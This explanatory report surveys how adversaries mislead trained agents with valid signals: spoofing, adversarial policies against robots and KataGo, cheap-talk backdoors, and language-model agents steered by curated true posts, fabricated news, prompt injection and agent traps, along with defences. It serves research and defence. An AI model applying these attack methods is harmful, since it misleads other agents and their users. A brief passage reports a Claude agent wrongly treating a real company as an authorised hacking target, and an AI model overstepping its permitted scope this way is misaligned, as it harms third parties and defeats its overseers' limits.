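Spoofing costs other traders money. In a numerical example from Williams and Skrzypacz, where 70% of traders know the asset's value, it widens the gap between average buying and selling prices from 1.08 to 1.19. It also makes prices less accurate and more volatile.

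Warning the market maker would achieve nothing, since it already expects spoofing. Penalties do deter spoofing in the model. In the market with the round numbers, an expected penalty of 0.3 per attempt keeps the share of spoofers at 10%, a penalty of 0.4 lowers it to just under 4%, and 0.5 eliminates spoofing. More frequent honest cancellations encourage spoofing because they make spoofers harder to detect. Spoofing is less profitable when there are few informed traders, because orders then hardly move the price, and also when there are many, because a reversal from selling to buying then looks suspicious.

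The model has no order book, and its spoofers cancel before they trade, whereas the adversary with the 60 lots traded first. Williams and Skrzypacz expect the result to carry over as long as honest traders sometimes cancel informative orders.

### When the observer knows less

The observers discussed so far know enough to discount the signal correctly. Real agents often don't, and they can then lose more by relying on the signal than by ignoring it.

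Some observers never consider that someone chose the signal. Emmons and colleagues describe a naive observer as one who sees a thermometer read 37 degrees and concludes that it is 37 degrees, without asking whether someone interfered with the reading. The market maker with the fixed rule was naive in this sense.

Other observers misjudge what the sender is doing. If the prosecutor secretly flagged everyone while the judge believed he was using the test in the table, she would convict all 100 defendants and be right about only 30. If she knew he could do this, she would ignore the flags, acquit everyone and be right about 70. A trading agent runs the same risk when a new adversary behaves unlike past traders.

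An observer can estimate the sender's aims correctly and still end up in a bad position. *Predatory Pricing* describes a firm that cuts its price from $60 to $40, just as it would if it had found a much cheaper way to produce. Its rival suspects a bluff but can't see the firm's costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rival will earn $10 million by staying if the firm is bluffing, lose $20 million by staying if it isn't, and earn $2 million by leaving for another business. The rival should stay only if the chance of a bluff is above 73%, so it will leave if it is 70% sure the firm is bluffing.

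Time is another constraint. Finding the best joint strategy in the games that Emmons and colleagues study is NEXP-hard, so no method can solve all such games in polynomial time. Deciding how far to trust one order is a much smaller problem, but a trading agent may have only milliseconds for it, which leaves no time to look for more evidence. Even a little more evidence would help the judge, for example, because a flag leaves her exactly undecided. An agent can instead learn the right discount by trial and error, but an adversary can exploit the way it learns.

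People sometimes discount signals too much. *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games* reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants played an established firm that could cut its price to hide high demand, and others played a newcomer that saw only its own profits. Newcomers mistakenly stayed out of the market even when the established firm had not cut its price.

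## Permitted moves that defeat trained agents

The market maker that expects spoofing knows how often a cancelled order is false, but an agent that has learned by trial and error usually has no such estimate. It has habits that earned rewards in training, and an adversary can search for situations in which those habits fail. An adversarial policy is a way of acting, usually found by training, that creates such situations for a particular opponent.

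### Training against a frozen victim

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. In 2019, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies*, turned this into an attack:

1. Take a trained agent, the victim, and freeze it so that it stops learning.
2. Put it in a game and treat its responses as part of the environment.
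3. Reward a second agent, the adversary, whenever the victim loses.
4. Train the adversary until it wins reliably.

The second step turns a game for two players into a problem for one. Suppose the game is in state s, the adversary does a and the victim does b. The rules of the game give the probability T(s′ | s, a, b) that the next state is s′. A frozen victim chooses b with a fixed probability π(b | s), so the adversary faces

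P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

A frozen victim no longer learns, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. For example, a frozen goalkeeper might dive 80% of the time towards whichever side the kicker leans. A kicker who leans left and shoots right will then score about 80% of the time, and can discover this by practising, without knowing why the goalkeeper dives that way. A goalkeeper who was still learning would soon stop following the lean.

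The adversary needs many practice games but no access to the victim's code, and it can change what the victim observes only by acting. Gleave and colleagues had markets in mind as well as robots. A trader can send orders that show up in a victim's data feed but can't alter other traders' orders. They consider it realistic to assume that the victim doesn't change, because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then stop changing it.

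In game-theoretic terms, the adversary approximates a best response to the victim. The victims in these experiments learned by playing against current or past versions of themselves (self-play). An idealised form of self-play reaches an equilibrium, and in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit a player at equilibrium. If an adversary reliably beats such a victim, the victim's self-play did not reach equilibrium.

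Gleave and colleagues rewarded their adversaries only for the final result. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the rewards. The model proposed several reward formulas, an adversary trained briefly on each, and a second language model picked the most effective one as the starting point for the next round. In a sumo contest between robots, the formulas included penalties for tilting and bonuses for destabilising the opponent. The researchers then identified the moments at which a random action would harm the victim most. At those moments, they gave the adversary extra reward for small changes in what the victim observed that caused large changes in what it did. They report higher success rates than earlier methods, although their adversary also had the advantage of seeing everything the victim saw.

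### Falling over without being touched

The 2019 experiments used simulated robots that had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversarial blocker stopped the runner in 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it.

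To test whether the runner was losing because it could see the adversarial blocker, Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value, so it could no longer see what the blocker was doing.

| Blocker | Wins when the runner sees it | Wins when the runner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Seeing its opponent helps the runner in ordinary matches but makes it perform much worse against the adversary. A rational observer who is free to ignore a signal can't do worse on average by receiving it, so the runner must have been responding wrongly to accurate information.

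The attack worked better in some games than in others. In sumo between humanoids, a robot that falls over loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of matches, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, less often than ordinary opponents did.

The adversary did much worse still in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. The positions of a humanoid's joints take 24 numbers, and those of a four-legged robot take 15. The comparison supports this explanation, but a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, which could also explain the difference.

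Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play ordinary opponents. One retrained against both did better, but an ordinary blocker now beat it 57% of the time, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversaries won by lying where the runner would trip over them. Because this is physical obstruction, the retraining may have removed the confusion it was aimed at.

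### Beating KataGo

These robots weren't especially good at their games, and better players might have been harder to confuse. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

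Go hides nothing. KataGo sees every stone, so an adversary can mislead it only about what the position will lead to.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, then passed too, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo was set to use. When Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

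The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired program when that program played without search, and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Even at 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo without the repair lost 36 of 50 games. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

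The adversary is a poor Go player, even though it beats KataGo, which beats top professionals. *Human games*, a web page by the same team, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat the adversary convincingly.

People can also use this strategy. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The expert beat Leela Zero too. A person who understands the strategy can adapt it to a new opponent, but the adversary kept choosing moves as if it were playing KataGo.

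### Attempts to defend it

Adversarial training means training an agent on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

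In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For one defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training an adversary to beat the latest KataGo.

The other defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer suspected that it had learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough.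 It cites evidence from image recognition that transformers handle unfamiliar data better than convolutional networks do but are not inherently better at resisting deliberate attacks.

The table gives the adversaries' win rates. More search makes the victim harder to beat, so the number of visits matters in each comparison.

| Defence | Old attack, before | Old attack, after | New or adapted attack |
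|---|---|---|---|
| No early passing | 99.9%, no search | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Ring positions in KataGo's training | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | May 2023 version: 47% at 4,096 visits; December 2023: 65% at 4,096; May 2024: 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 97% at 4,096 visits | Under 5% at 256 visits | Last round's adversary: 42% at 65,536 visits; separately trained adversary: 81% at 512 and 4% at 4,096 |
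| Vision transformer | 97.3% at 4,096 visits, against KataGo | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Each defence worked against the old attack but failed against an adversary trained against the defended program. Nearly all the successful attacks still captured rings, though the size of the ring and the stones inside it varied in ways that make little difference to a human defender. The exception was an adversary that beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from taking a stone back.

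The defences did make attacks less reliable and increase the resources they required. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, the ring attack on the December 2023 version won 27% of games at 65,536 visits, down from 65% at 4,096. The separately trained adversary in the table lost almost all its effect when its victim searched eight times as much.

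The last adversary of the nine rounds used only 26% as much computing as its victim, but nearly all of the victim's computing went into KataGo's original training. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The defender must still keep using computing to find new attacks to train on, because resistance to one attack doesn't carry over reliably to the next.

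### Bystanders

An adversary doesn't have to be the victim's opponent or take any part in its task. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) placed a simulated robot and a simulated human on opposite sides of a road that neither could cross. The robot earned up to 6 points for loading two boxes onto a cart and lost 0.005 points per time step. It received the exact position of everything, including the human, who was irrelevant to the task.

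The robots trained alongside a human who moved at random and scored close to the maximum. Lim and Soh then trained humans to make the robots fail. Some of these humans learned to loiter near a corner of the map, and the robot then froze, often for the rest of the episode. Average scores fell by as much as 126%. Scores could be negative because a robot that never finishes loses 2.5 points in time penalties over 500 steps. Some of the trained humans also disrupted robots they had never met, occasionally more severely than the robot they had trained against.

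The human could influence the robot mainly through two numbers, its coordinates on the map. An adversary may benefit from having many numbers to manipulate, but this experiment shows that it doesn't need them.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues extended the idea to larger environments in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their adversaries were neutral parties in the strategy game StarCraft II and neutral cars in a driving simulator. A neutral party usually doesn't know how the victim is scored, so the researchers rewarded it for visible signs of the victim's failure, namely damage and delay. A second network estimated these from the part of the environment the adversary could see. The attack cut victims' win rates by 87 to 96% on four StarCraft maps, by 80% on a motorway and by 40% at an intersection. The existing defences the researchers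 tried did not stop it.

These figures probably mix two effects. A neutral car can delay another car by confusing its driving program or by getting in its way, and the reward for delay counts both. The road in Lim and Soh's study rules out obstruction, so their results are clearer evidence that changing what a driving program observes can be enough to make it perform worse.

### Messages that should not matter

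*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) limits the adversary further, letting it only attach a message to everything a learning agent observes. The message can't hide anything, change the rewards or directly affect what happens next, and the same state always comes with the same message. Lu and colleagues compare these messages to tags on online content, interactive billboards beside a road, and orders placed far from the current market price.

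They prove that such messages have no effect on a tabular learner, which stores a separate entry for every combination of state and message and starts with no preference between messages. Changing the messages only relabels the entries. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so learning from one state also changes its behaviour in others, and the messages affect how that behaviour changes.

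Adversarial messages made agents learn much worse in several simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. In the pole task, what the agent learned from the early part of an episode interfered with what it learned from the end. When Lu and colleagues trained the message sender to help, what the agent learned from the two parts reinforced each other, and it learned faster.

The adversary could also use its messages during training to gain control of an agent later. One agent learned to move a robot arm to a blue circle while the adversary's messages created a hidden association in the agent's network. After training, the adversary changed the messages and directed the arm to a target of its choice, almost as well as a program that controlled the arm directly.

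The adversary never sees the victim's weights or actions, but its designer has to run the victim's entire training many times in advance. For the pole task, that meant training about 8.4 million agents, which took two hours on four graphics processors. Nobody could do this with a victim that takes months to train, though an attack developed on small agents might conceivably transfer. Lu and colleagues recommend removing inputs that other parties can control and the task doesn't need. A billboard is easy to remove, but distant orders in a market are harder because they may carry some information.

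### An intruder's ordinary traffic

The robot and game examples are artificial, but researchers at MITRE, a US research organisation, and the National Security Agency have tested the idea in cyberdefence. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to defend a simulated network of ten computers against an intruder trying to steal a valuable file. The agent sees counts of events on each machine, such as file transfers, logins and failed requests, and can isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network.

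When the intruder followed known attack methods, the best version of the agent learned to lure it into the decoy network, where the intruder stole a fake file. The researchers then let the intruder add actions that resembled ordinary user activity. With the same learning method and settings, the agent failed to learn a suitable defence, and the intruder usually stole the real file.

Every count was accurate, and Molina-Markham and colleagues stress that encryption can already protect logs from tampering. They describe how a more sophisticated intruder could work out which counts would bias the agent most, and then which ordinary actions would be most likely to produce them. The case falls just outside the definition of a misleading valid signal because the intruder works from computers it has broken into and so lacks permission, like the thief who enters an order through a stolen account.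 An employee with a legitimate login could send the same signals with permission.

The experiment is a single demonstration on a small network. The extra noise alone might have caused some of the damage, in which case heavy use by honest users could harm the agent too.

### Unfamiliar situations or a flawed rule

One well-supported explanation for all these failures is that the victims had never met such situations. Gleave and colleagues found that the activity inside their victims' networks was less typical against the adversary than against any other opponent, including one that moved at random. Lim and Soh found that their robots had seen the human in only a small part of its side of the map during training. When they trained new robots with a human who wandered more widely, the effect disappeared, and average scores stayed between 5.27 and 5.60 whichever human was present.

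But unfamiliar behavior alone rarely defeats a trained agent. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp were also unfamiliar, yet they won less than 1% of the time in sumo and the running contest. They won 30 to 50% of the time in the penalty shootout, the only other contest. When cheap talk is used while the victim is learning, it doesn't depend on unfamiliar messages, because the victim trains on the messages from the start.

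The other explanation is that the agent has learned a flawed rule that happens to give good results in training. Unfamiliar situations reveal the flaw but don't cause it. KataGo fits this explanation better. After its developers added ring positions to its training, it could handle the rings it had practised on but still lost to variants that a human amateur would find no harder than those. If it had lacked only examples, the ones it received should have taught it the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because an opponent that shares KataGo's misjudgement about rings will never exploit it.

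How well adversarial training works depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is unfamiliarity, wider training should solve it wherever someone can cover the possibilities. That was feasible for a human walking along one side of a road, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions. If the problem is a flawed rule, more examples may only teach the agent exceptions to it. Tseng and colleagues still think a large enough collection of attacks might work if someone finds a more efficient way to generate varied ones. They also suggest training methods that expose an agent to many different strategies or aim directly for an equilibrium.

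The old attack is a poor test of a defence. KataGo's record of 50 wins in 50 games made the weakness look fixed until the adversary resumed training. Tseng and colleagues mention another possibility, which is to let the agent keep learning while it is in use instead of freezing it. The adversary would then have to beat an agent that keeps changing, but it could also influence what the agent learns.

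## Language-model agents misled by true evidence

Agents built on language models mostly observe text. News reports, posts and reviews seldom state how one fact relates to another, so an agent that summarises them has to infer the connection. Grok Bot searches posts on X and uses them to write accounts of current events, and Reddit's AI search condenses discussions into answers. Anyone who posts on these sites can influence what these agents conclude without writing anything false.

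### How true posts lead to an unsupported conclusion

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feed with true posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers at an airport. An agent that reads them may conclude that the airport has closed, although no post contains that claim.

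An example with invented numbers shows the agent's mistake. Suppose the agent initially puts the probability that the airport has closed at 2%, and each post is twice as likely to appear if the airport has closed as if it hasn't. Five independent posts would multiply the odds by 2^5 = 32 and raise the probability to about 40%. But if a single storm explains everything in the posts, five posts carry little more information than one, and the probability should rise only to about 4%.

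It should rise even less if somebody chose the posts. By Bayes' rule,

P(closed | posts shown) ∝ P(posts shown | closed) × P(closed)

On any bad day, someone who wants the agent to believe the airport has closed can search thousands of posts and find five that suggest it. The agent would then see much the same posts whether or not the airport had closed, so its estimate of the chance of a closure should stay close to 2%. An agent that treats the five posts as a random sample is naive in the same way as the thermometer reader.

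The order of the posts can also mislead a model. One feed in the experiments by Hu and colleagues concerned the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. Posts near the start placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the scene, and later posts reported his death. A model that reported 92% confidence in its reading of the feed accepted that he was the first victim because he appeared early in the story. In another feed, a count of 13 people appeared alongside reports of hostages in a Sydney café, and the model took 13 to be the number of hostages.

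Agents also make such leaps without an adversary. Hu and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic reported in September 2026, involving a Claude agent in an authorised hacking exercise. The agent correctly observed that a real company's name resembled the fictional target's and that the company's systems were reachable from the exercise network. It concluded that the company was part of the exercise, although neither fact meant it had permission to attack.

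### An experiment with 1,090 rumours

To measure how often this works when done deliberately, Hu and colleagues collected 1,090 rumours circulated on Twitter during six events: the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney siege, the Ferguson protests, the Ottawa shooting, the Germanwings crash and Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view. They also had 4,950 posts about the same events from threads labelled as true or non-rumours.

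Three instances of the model GPT-4.1-mini worked on each rumour. The first selected material and wrote an account that made the rumour plausible. The second divided the account into short posts and arranged them. The third checked the posts against the source material and sent drafts back if they were inaccurate or unpersuasive. The researchers barred the instances from presenting the rumour as established and excluded source posts that stated it. The procedure is called Generative Montage, after the film-editing effect in which viewers read different emotions into the same neutral face depending on the shots around it.

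Five instances of the model under test then read each finished feed. Each instance first reported what it took to be the main claim and how confident it was. It saw the rumour only after that, and then reported whether the feed supported it.

Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The average acceptance rate was 74.4% for the eight proprietary models and 70.3% for the six with public weights. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of all runs ended with the model accepting the rumour after reporting a confidence of 0.8 or more.

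The feed, rather than memory of the training data, probably led the models to accept the rumours. In a follow-up with 158 of the rumours, three small models accepted 6%, 6% and 20% from general knowledge without a feed, and 57%, 60% and 89% with it.

On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, Hu and colleagues also tried simpler versions of the procedure.

| Procedure | Rumours accepted |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 77.0% |
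| Without the step that arranges the posts | 69.7% |
| Without revision after feedback | 63.5% |
| One model with one prompt | 26.8% |

Arranging the posts added about 7 points and revision about 14, so neither explains the whole 50-point gap between the first row and the last. The casual attempt, a single prompt, was much less effective than the sustained one, but it also used different instructions and far fewer calls to the model, so the amount of effort may explain part of the difference.

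No single post accounts for the effect. In a separate set of 223 misleading feeds, the researchers measured how strongly each post moved a model on its own, then deleted the strongest post from the full feed. This reversed the model's acceptance of the claim in 15.5% of the feeds on average, compared with 4.8% when they deleted another post at random. Adding the strongest posts to ordinary reporting on the same event did not consistently raise the models' belief in the claim. A moderator who judges posts one at a time would therefore find little to object to.

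### How well the experiment fits the definition

A misleading valid signal requires an error, an accurate record, a permitted action and a purpose. The purpose is clear here, but the other three conditions need closer examination.

The researchers counted a rumour as a target if it was labelled "false" or "unverified", and some unverified rumours may be true. A model that accepts an unverified rumour is wrong about what the feed establishes but may be right about the world. This still meets the error condition, but an acceptance rate of 74% doesn't mean that the models came to believe falsehoods 74% of the time.

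An earlier version of the work from January 2026, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, was less careful about this. It defined a successful attack as one in which every item is true and yet

P(fabricated story | items) > P(true story | items)

It reported nearly the same rates, 74.4% and 70.6%, as success in inducing belief in fabricated conclusions. The November version describes the result as unsupported acceptance, which is what the experiment measured.

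The posts' accuracy depends on GPT-4.1-mini, which checked them. The same model accepted 72.7% of the rumours when it read the feeds as a victim, so it may have let some overstatements through. Some feeds also left the reader little to infer. In the Ottawa example, the rumour was that the suspect was a convert to Islam, and the draft already mentioned reports of a conversion.

The experiment is weakest as an example of permitted actions, because the posts appeared under several invented identities, all controlled by the attacker. The researchers simulated these accounts and never posted anything publicly, but a real attacker would need a network of fake accounts, which platforms commonly forbid. Such accounts also give the false impression that several people independently reported what they saw. A newspaper or company could select and arrange true items under its own name without breaking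 any rule. The experiment doesn't show how well that would work, since an agent might be warier of seven posts from one interested party than of seven from apparent strangers.

### When the evidence is false

Experiments with fabricated evidence fail the accuracy condition, but they help explain how agents respond to evidence in general. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models invent evidence, such as expert statements and leaked reports, for false claims and refine it until readers could not easily refute any of it. They then asked seven models to rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The evidence raised the average rating by 93%. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91. In 29% of cases, a model that had given cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, switched to riskier advice. People might have done no better, because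 human experts who reviewed the evidence judged 89.5% of it credible.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-4o-mini a trading policy, price indicators and a news feed, and let it decide whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US stocks. They then tried to change its decisions by adding a few sentences to the feed. Injected instructions, such as telling the agent to ignore the policy, changed the decision 14% of the time, while fabricated information changed it 62% of the time. Two news items of about 30 words each changed the decision on every stock in every run.

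An agent can resist prompt injection well and still be easy to steer with supposed facts. An injected instruction conflicts with the agent's policy, but a report that a chief executive has been arrested is the kind of news the agent is meant to act on. Acting on true but misleading evidence would also fit the policy.

One type of attack in this study came closer to selecting true evidence. It presented a few chosen indicators and changed 52.5% of decisions. But it also told the agent to use only those indicators, so it did not test selection by itself.

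The agent responded strongly to how a claim was worded. In a small test on one stock, the report of the arrest lost all its effect when Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the words that made it sound urgent. The agent had not checked the source in either case. The effect of false information also depended on what else the agent knew. A fake panel of price indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to hold, but only 12% when it had been about to buy, because the real indicators already gave it reasons to buy.

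In a companion study from September, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, sold an entire holding after one fake headline. They did the same after reading the fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided as these models did, the headline caused a crash in every run. One misleading item can therefore affect a whole market when agents read the same feed and react alike.

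Smaller distortions have smaller effects. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made slight changes to real news about Bitcoin, such as altering a figure or a stated cause, and changed 26.67% of a trading agent's decisions. Their attack could also alter the agent's instructions to make it overconfident or loss-averse. An outsider who only publishes text could not do this, so the rate for edited news alone may be lower.

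### Sellers and buying agents

A seller can often influence a customer's shopping agent using only true statements. Suppose one in five buyers likes a dog toy. After 50 sales, the seller has ten genuine, enthusiastic reviews to quote. An agent that sees only those ten will overrate the toy, as would a person who heard only those ten from a salesman. SecurityWeek's *When Information Becomes the Attack Surface* describes a similar case, in which an agent looking for a supplier finds many pages that praise one company and raise doubts about its competitors.

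Sellers may be able to influence an agent without choosing which facts it sees. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, cites experiments in which language models judged options differently depending on the options' order or labels, and judged the same text differently depending on its supposed author. Models also used relevant information less well when it was in the middle of a long input than when it was at the beginning or end. Whoever orders a product list can therefore affect an agent's choice even if every price and description is correct.

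Software that sets prices has a similar weakness. Wang and Saxena mention an experiment in which language-model agents changed their prices when the researchers altered the formatting of numbers, the order of competitors or the accompanying commentary, without changing the values. A competitor that can choose how its prices appear may be able to exploit this weakness without misstating any prices.

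Agents can also be steered by material that isn't evidence about their task. In another experiment that Franklin and colleagues cite, shopping agents read distressing stories before choosing groceries within a budget, and their baskets were consistently less nutritious. The stories contained no information about food, so they gave the agents no basis for a false conclusion about it. The effect is more like a disturbance than a misleading signal, and checking the agents' conclusions against the evidence would not reveal it.

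### The DeepMind classification

Franklin and colleagues define an agent trap as content designed to misdirect or exploit an agent, placed in a web page or other digital resource. They sort traps by the part of the system they attack.

| Class | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands hidden in a page's code |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | One-sided phrasing and framing |
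| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False documents in a database the agent consults |
| Behavioural control | Action | Text telling the agent to send out private data |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | Fake identities that sway a joint decision |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human supervisor | Output that exploits the supervisor's biases |

Generative Montage is mainly semantic manipulation because it gives the agent no commands, but it also uses fake identities, a technique from the systemic class. That class also includes "compositional fragments", which sound similar to Generative Montage but are harmless-looking pieces of an attack that form a working trigger when several agents combine them. The posts about Ahmed Merabet contained no hidden trigger, and the reader introduced the only error.

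This classification is useful for deciding which part of an agent to protect, but it doesn't separate true content from false. An article that praises a supplier by inventing test results and one that praises it by leaving out the bad results could both count as semantic manipulation, but fact-checking would catch only the first.

The evidence for the six classes is also uneven. The paper describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical, although The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes Franklin as saying that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks".

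### Better models and more reasoning

If agents draw unsupported conclusions because they reason badly, better models should draw them less often. The acceptance rates that Hu and colleagues report partly support this. The table lists each model family from smallest to largest, except Claude, which is listed from oldest to newest.

| Models | Rumours accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, mini, full size | 85.5%, 72.7%, 65.9% |
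| GPT-4o mini, full size | 83.1%, 77.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 91.5%, 76.7%, 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 billion parameters | 55.4%, 67.1%, 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5, 7, 14 billion | 71.6%, 79.2%, 76.8% |

The proprietary models improved with size or release date, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better than its predecessors. Among the Qwen models, the larger ones did worse. Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, is the newest of the 14 and was a small model even then, so the table is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The improvement among the proprietary models is a reason to expect lower rates from those newer models, but 42% would still be too high for an agent that acts on its conclusions.

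Longer reasoning did not help in these tests. When Hu and colleagues told two small models to reason step by step, acceptance rose from 67.8% to 70.9% in one and from 74.9% to 81.7% in the other. The DeepSeek models, which are trained to reason, also accepted more rumours than Qwen models of the same size. The January paper concluded that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. Wan and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from Qwen-Turbo, but in their results the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo was at least as easy to persuade. Reasoning is therefore not a reliable protection, though there is too little evidence to show that it generally makes models easier to mislead.

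Wang and Saxena's trading experiments suggest why more careful thought protects agents so little. It can expose a contradiction, but a well-chosen set of true posts contains none. When they replaced GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o, fake indicator panels stopped working altogether, because they contradicted real indicators that the agent could see. Fabricated news about the company still succeeded 93% of the time, because nothing in the agent's input contradicted it. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, changed its decision in 45% of cases overall, about the same as GPT-4o. It ignored the arrest story for two stocks in which it had no position, but often acted on it for three that it held.

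### Votes and second opinions

Another common safeguard is to ask several agents and take the majority answer. In the rumour experiment, a majority of the five readers accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family. Voting corrects errors only when most voters are right. If five readers each accept a rumour 70% of the time and err independently, a majority will accept it 84% of the time, though five copies of one model reading the same feed are not independent.

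Hu and colleagues also gave the feed and the five readers' reports to a judge, the larger of the DeepSeek models. It accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumours. This is a little better than the 76.8% it accepted as an ordinary reader, but the judge had no evidence beyond what the readers had.

In trading, the result depended on how the agents worked together. Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three kinds of team on eight stocks:

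- The single agent changed its decision in 75% of attacks.
- In a debate, three analysts exchanged views for two rounds before a trader decided. The attacks succeeded 74% of the time.
- In a chain, a news analyst reported to a risk reviewer, who reported to the trader. This cut the success rate to 28%.
- In a star, specialists in company fundamentals, price indicators and market mood each reported to a coordinator, who advised the trader. The attacks succeeded only 9% of the time.

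The debate produced an apparent consensus around the false story. In the star, the coordinator could weigh the story against price indicators that didn't support it, and the trader received a hedged summary. A second opinion thus seems to help when it draws on different evidence, which the judge of the rumours didn't have. But only one of the eight stocks led to a trade when there was no attack, so the test can't show whether the star would also make the costly mistake of ignoring a genuine report of an arrest.

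### Checking sources, motives and support

Provenance is a record of where an item came from. It would stop many fabricated stories, because an agent could refuse to act on a company announcement that the company hadn't signed. None of the 15 published designs for trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed combines provenance with a check against other sources. Provenance helps less when the evidence is true, just as signed messages would not have stopped the 60-lot order. But it could still reveal that seven accounts have one owner, or that every favourable article came from the seller, and the agent could account for how the evidence was selected.

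Wan and colleagues tried to supply that kind of suspicion directly by having a second model read the evidence, infer what its author may be trying to achieve and warn the first model before it judges the claim. They report that the warnings consistently reduced the effect of fabricated evidence. The defence could also apply to true evidence, since it doesn't depend on finding a false statement. But honest people also write to persuade. A company that truthfully announces a product recall wants its customers to believe it, so a defence like this has to reduce belief in false claims without reducing belief in well-supported ones.

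The monitor that Hu and colleagues built ignores motives and looks at what each post establishes. GPT-4.1-mini compares every post with the claim and puts it into one of four groups: posts that would prove the claim if they were accurate (p), posts that only suggest it (s), posts that count against it (c), and irrelevant posts. For a feed of n posts, the monitor calculates

promotion = (p + s − c) / (n/2, rounded up)

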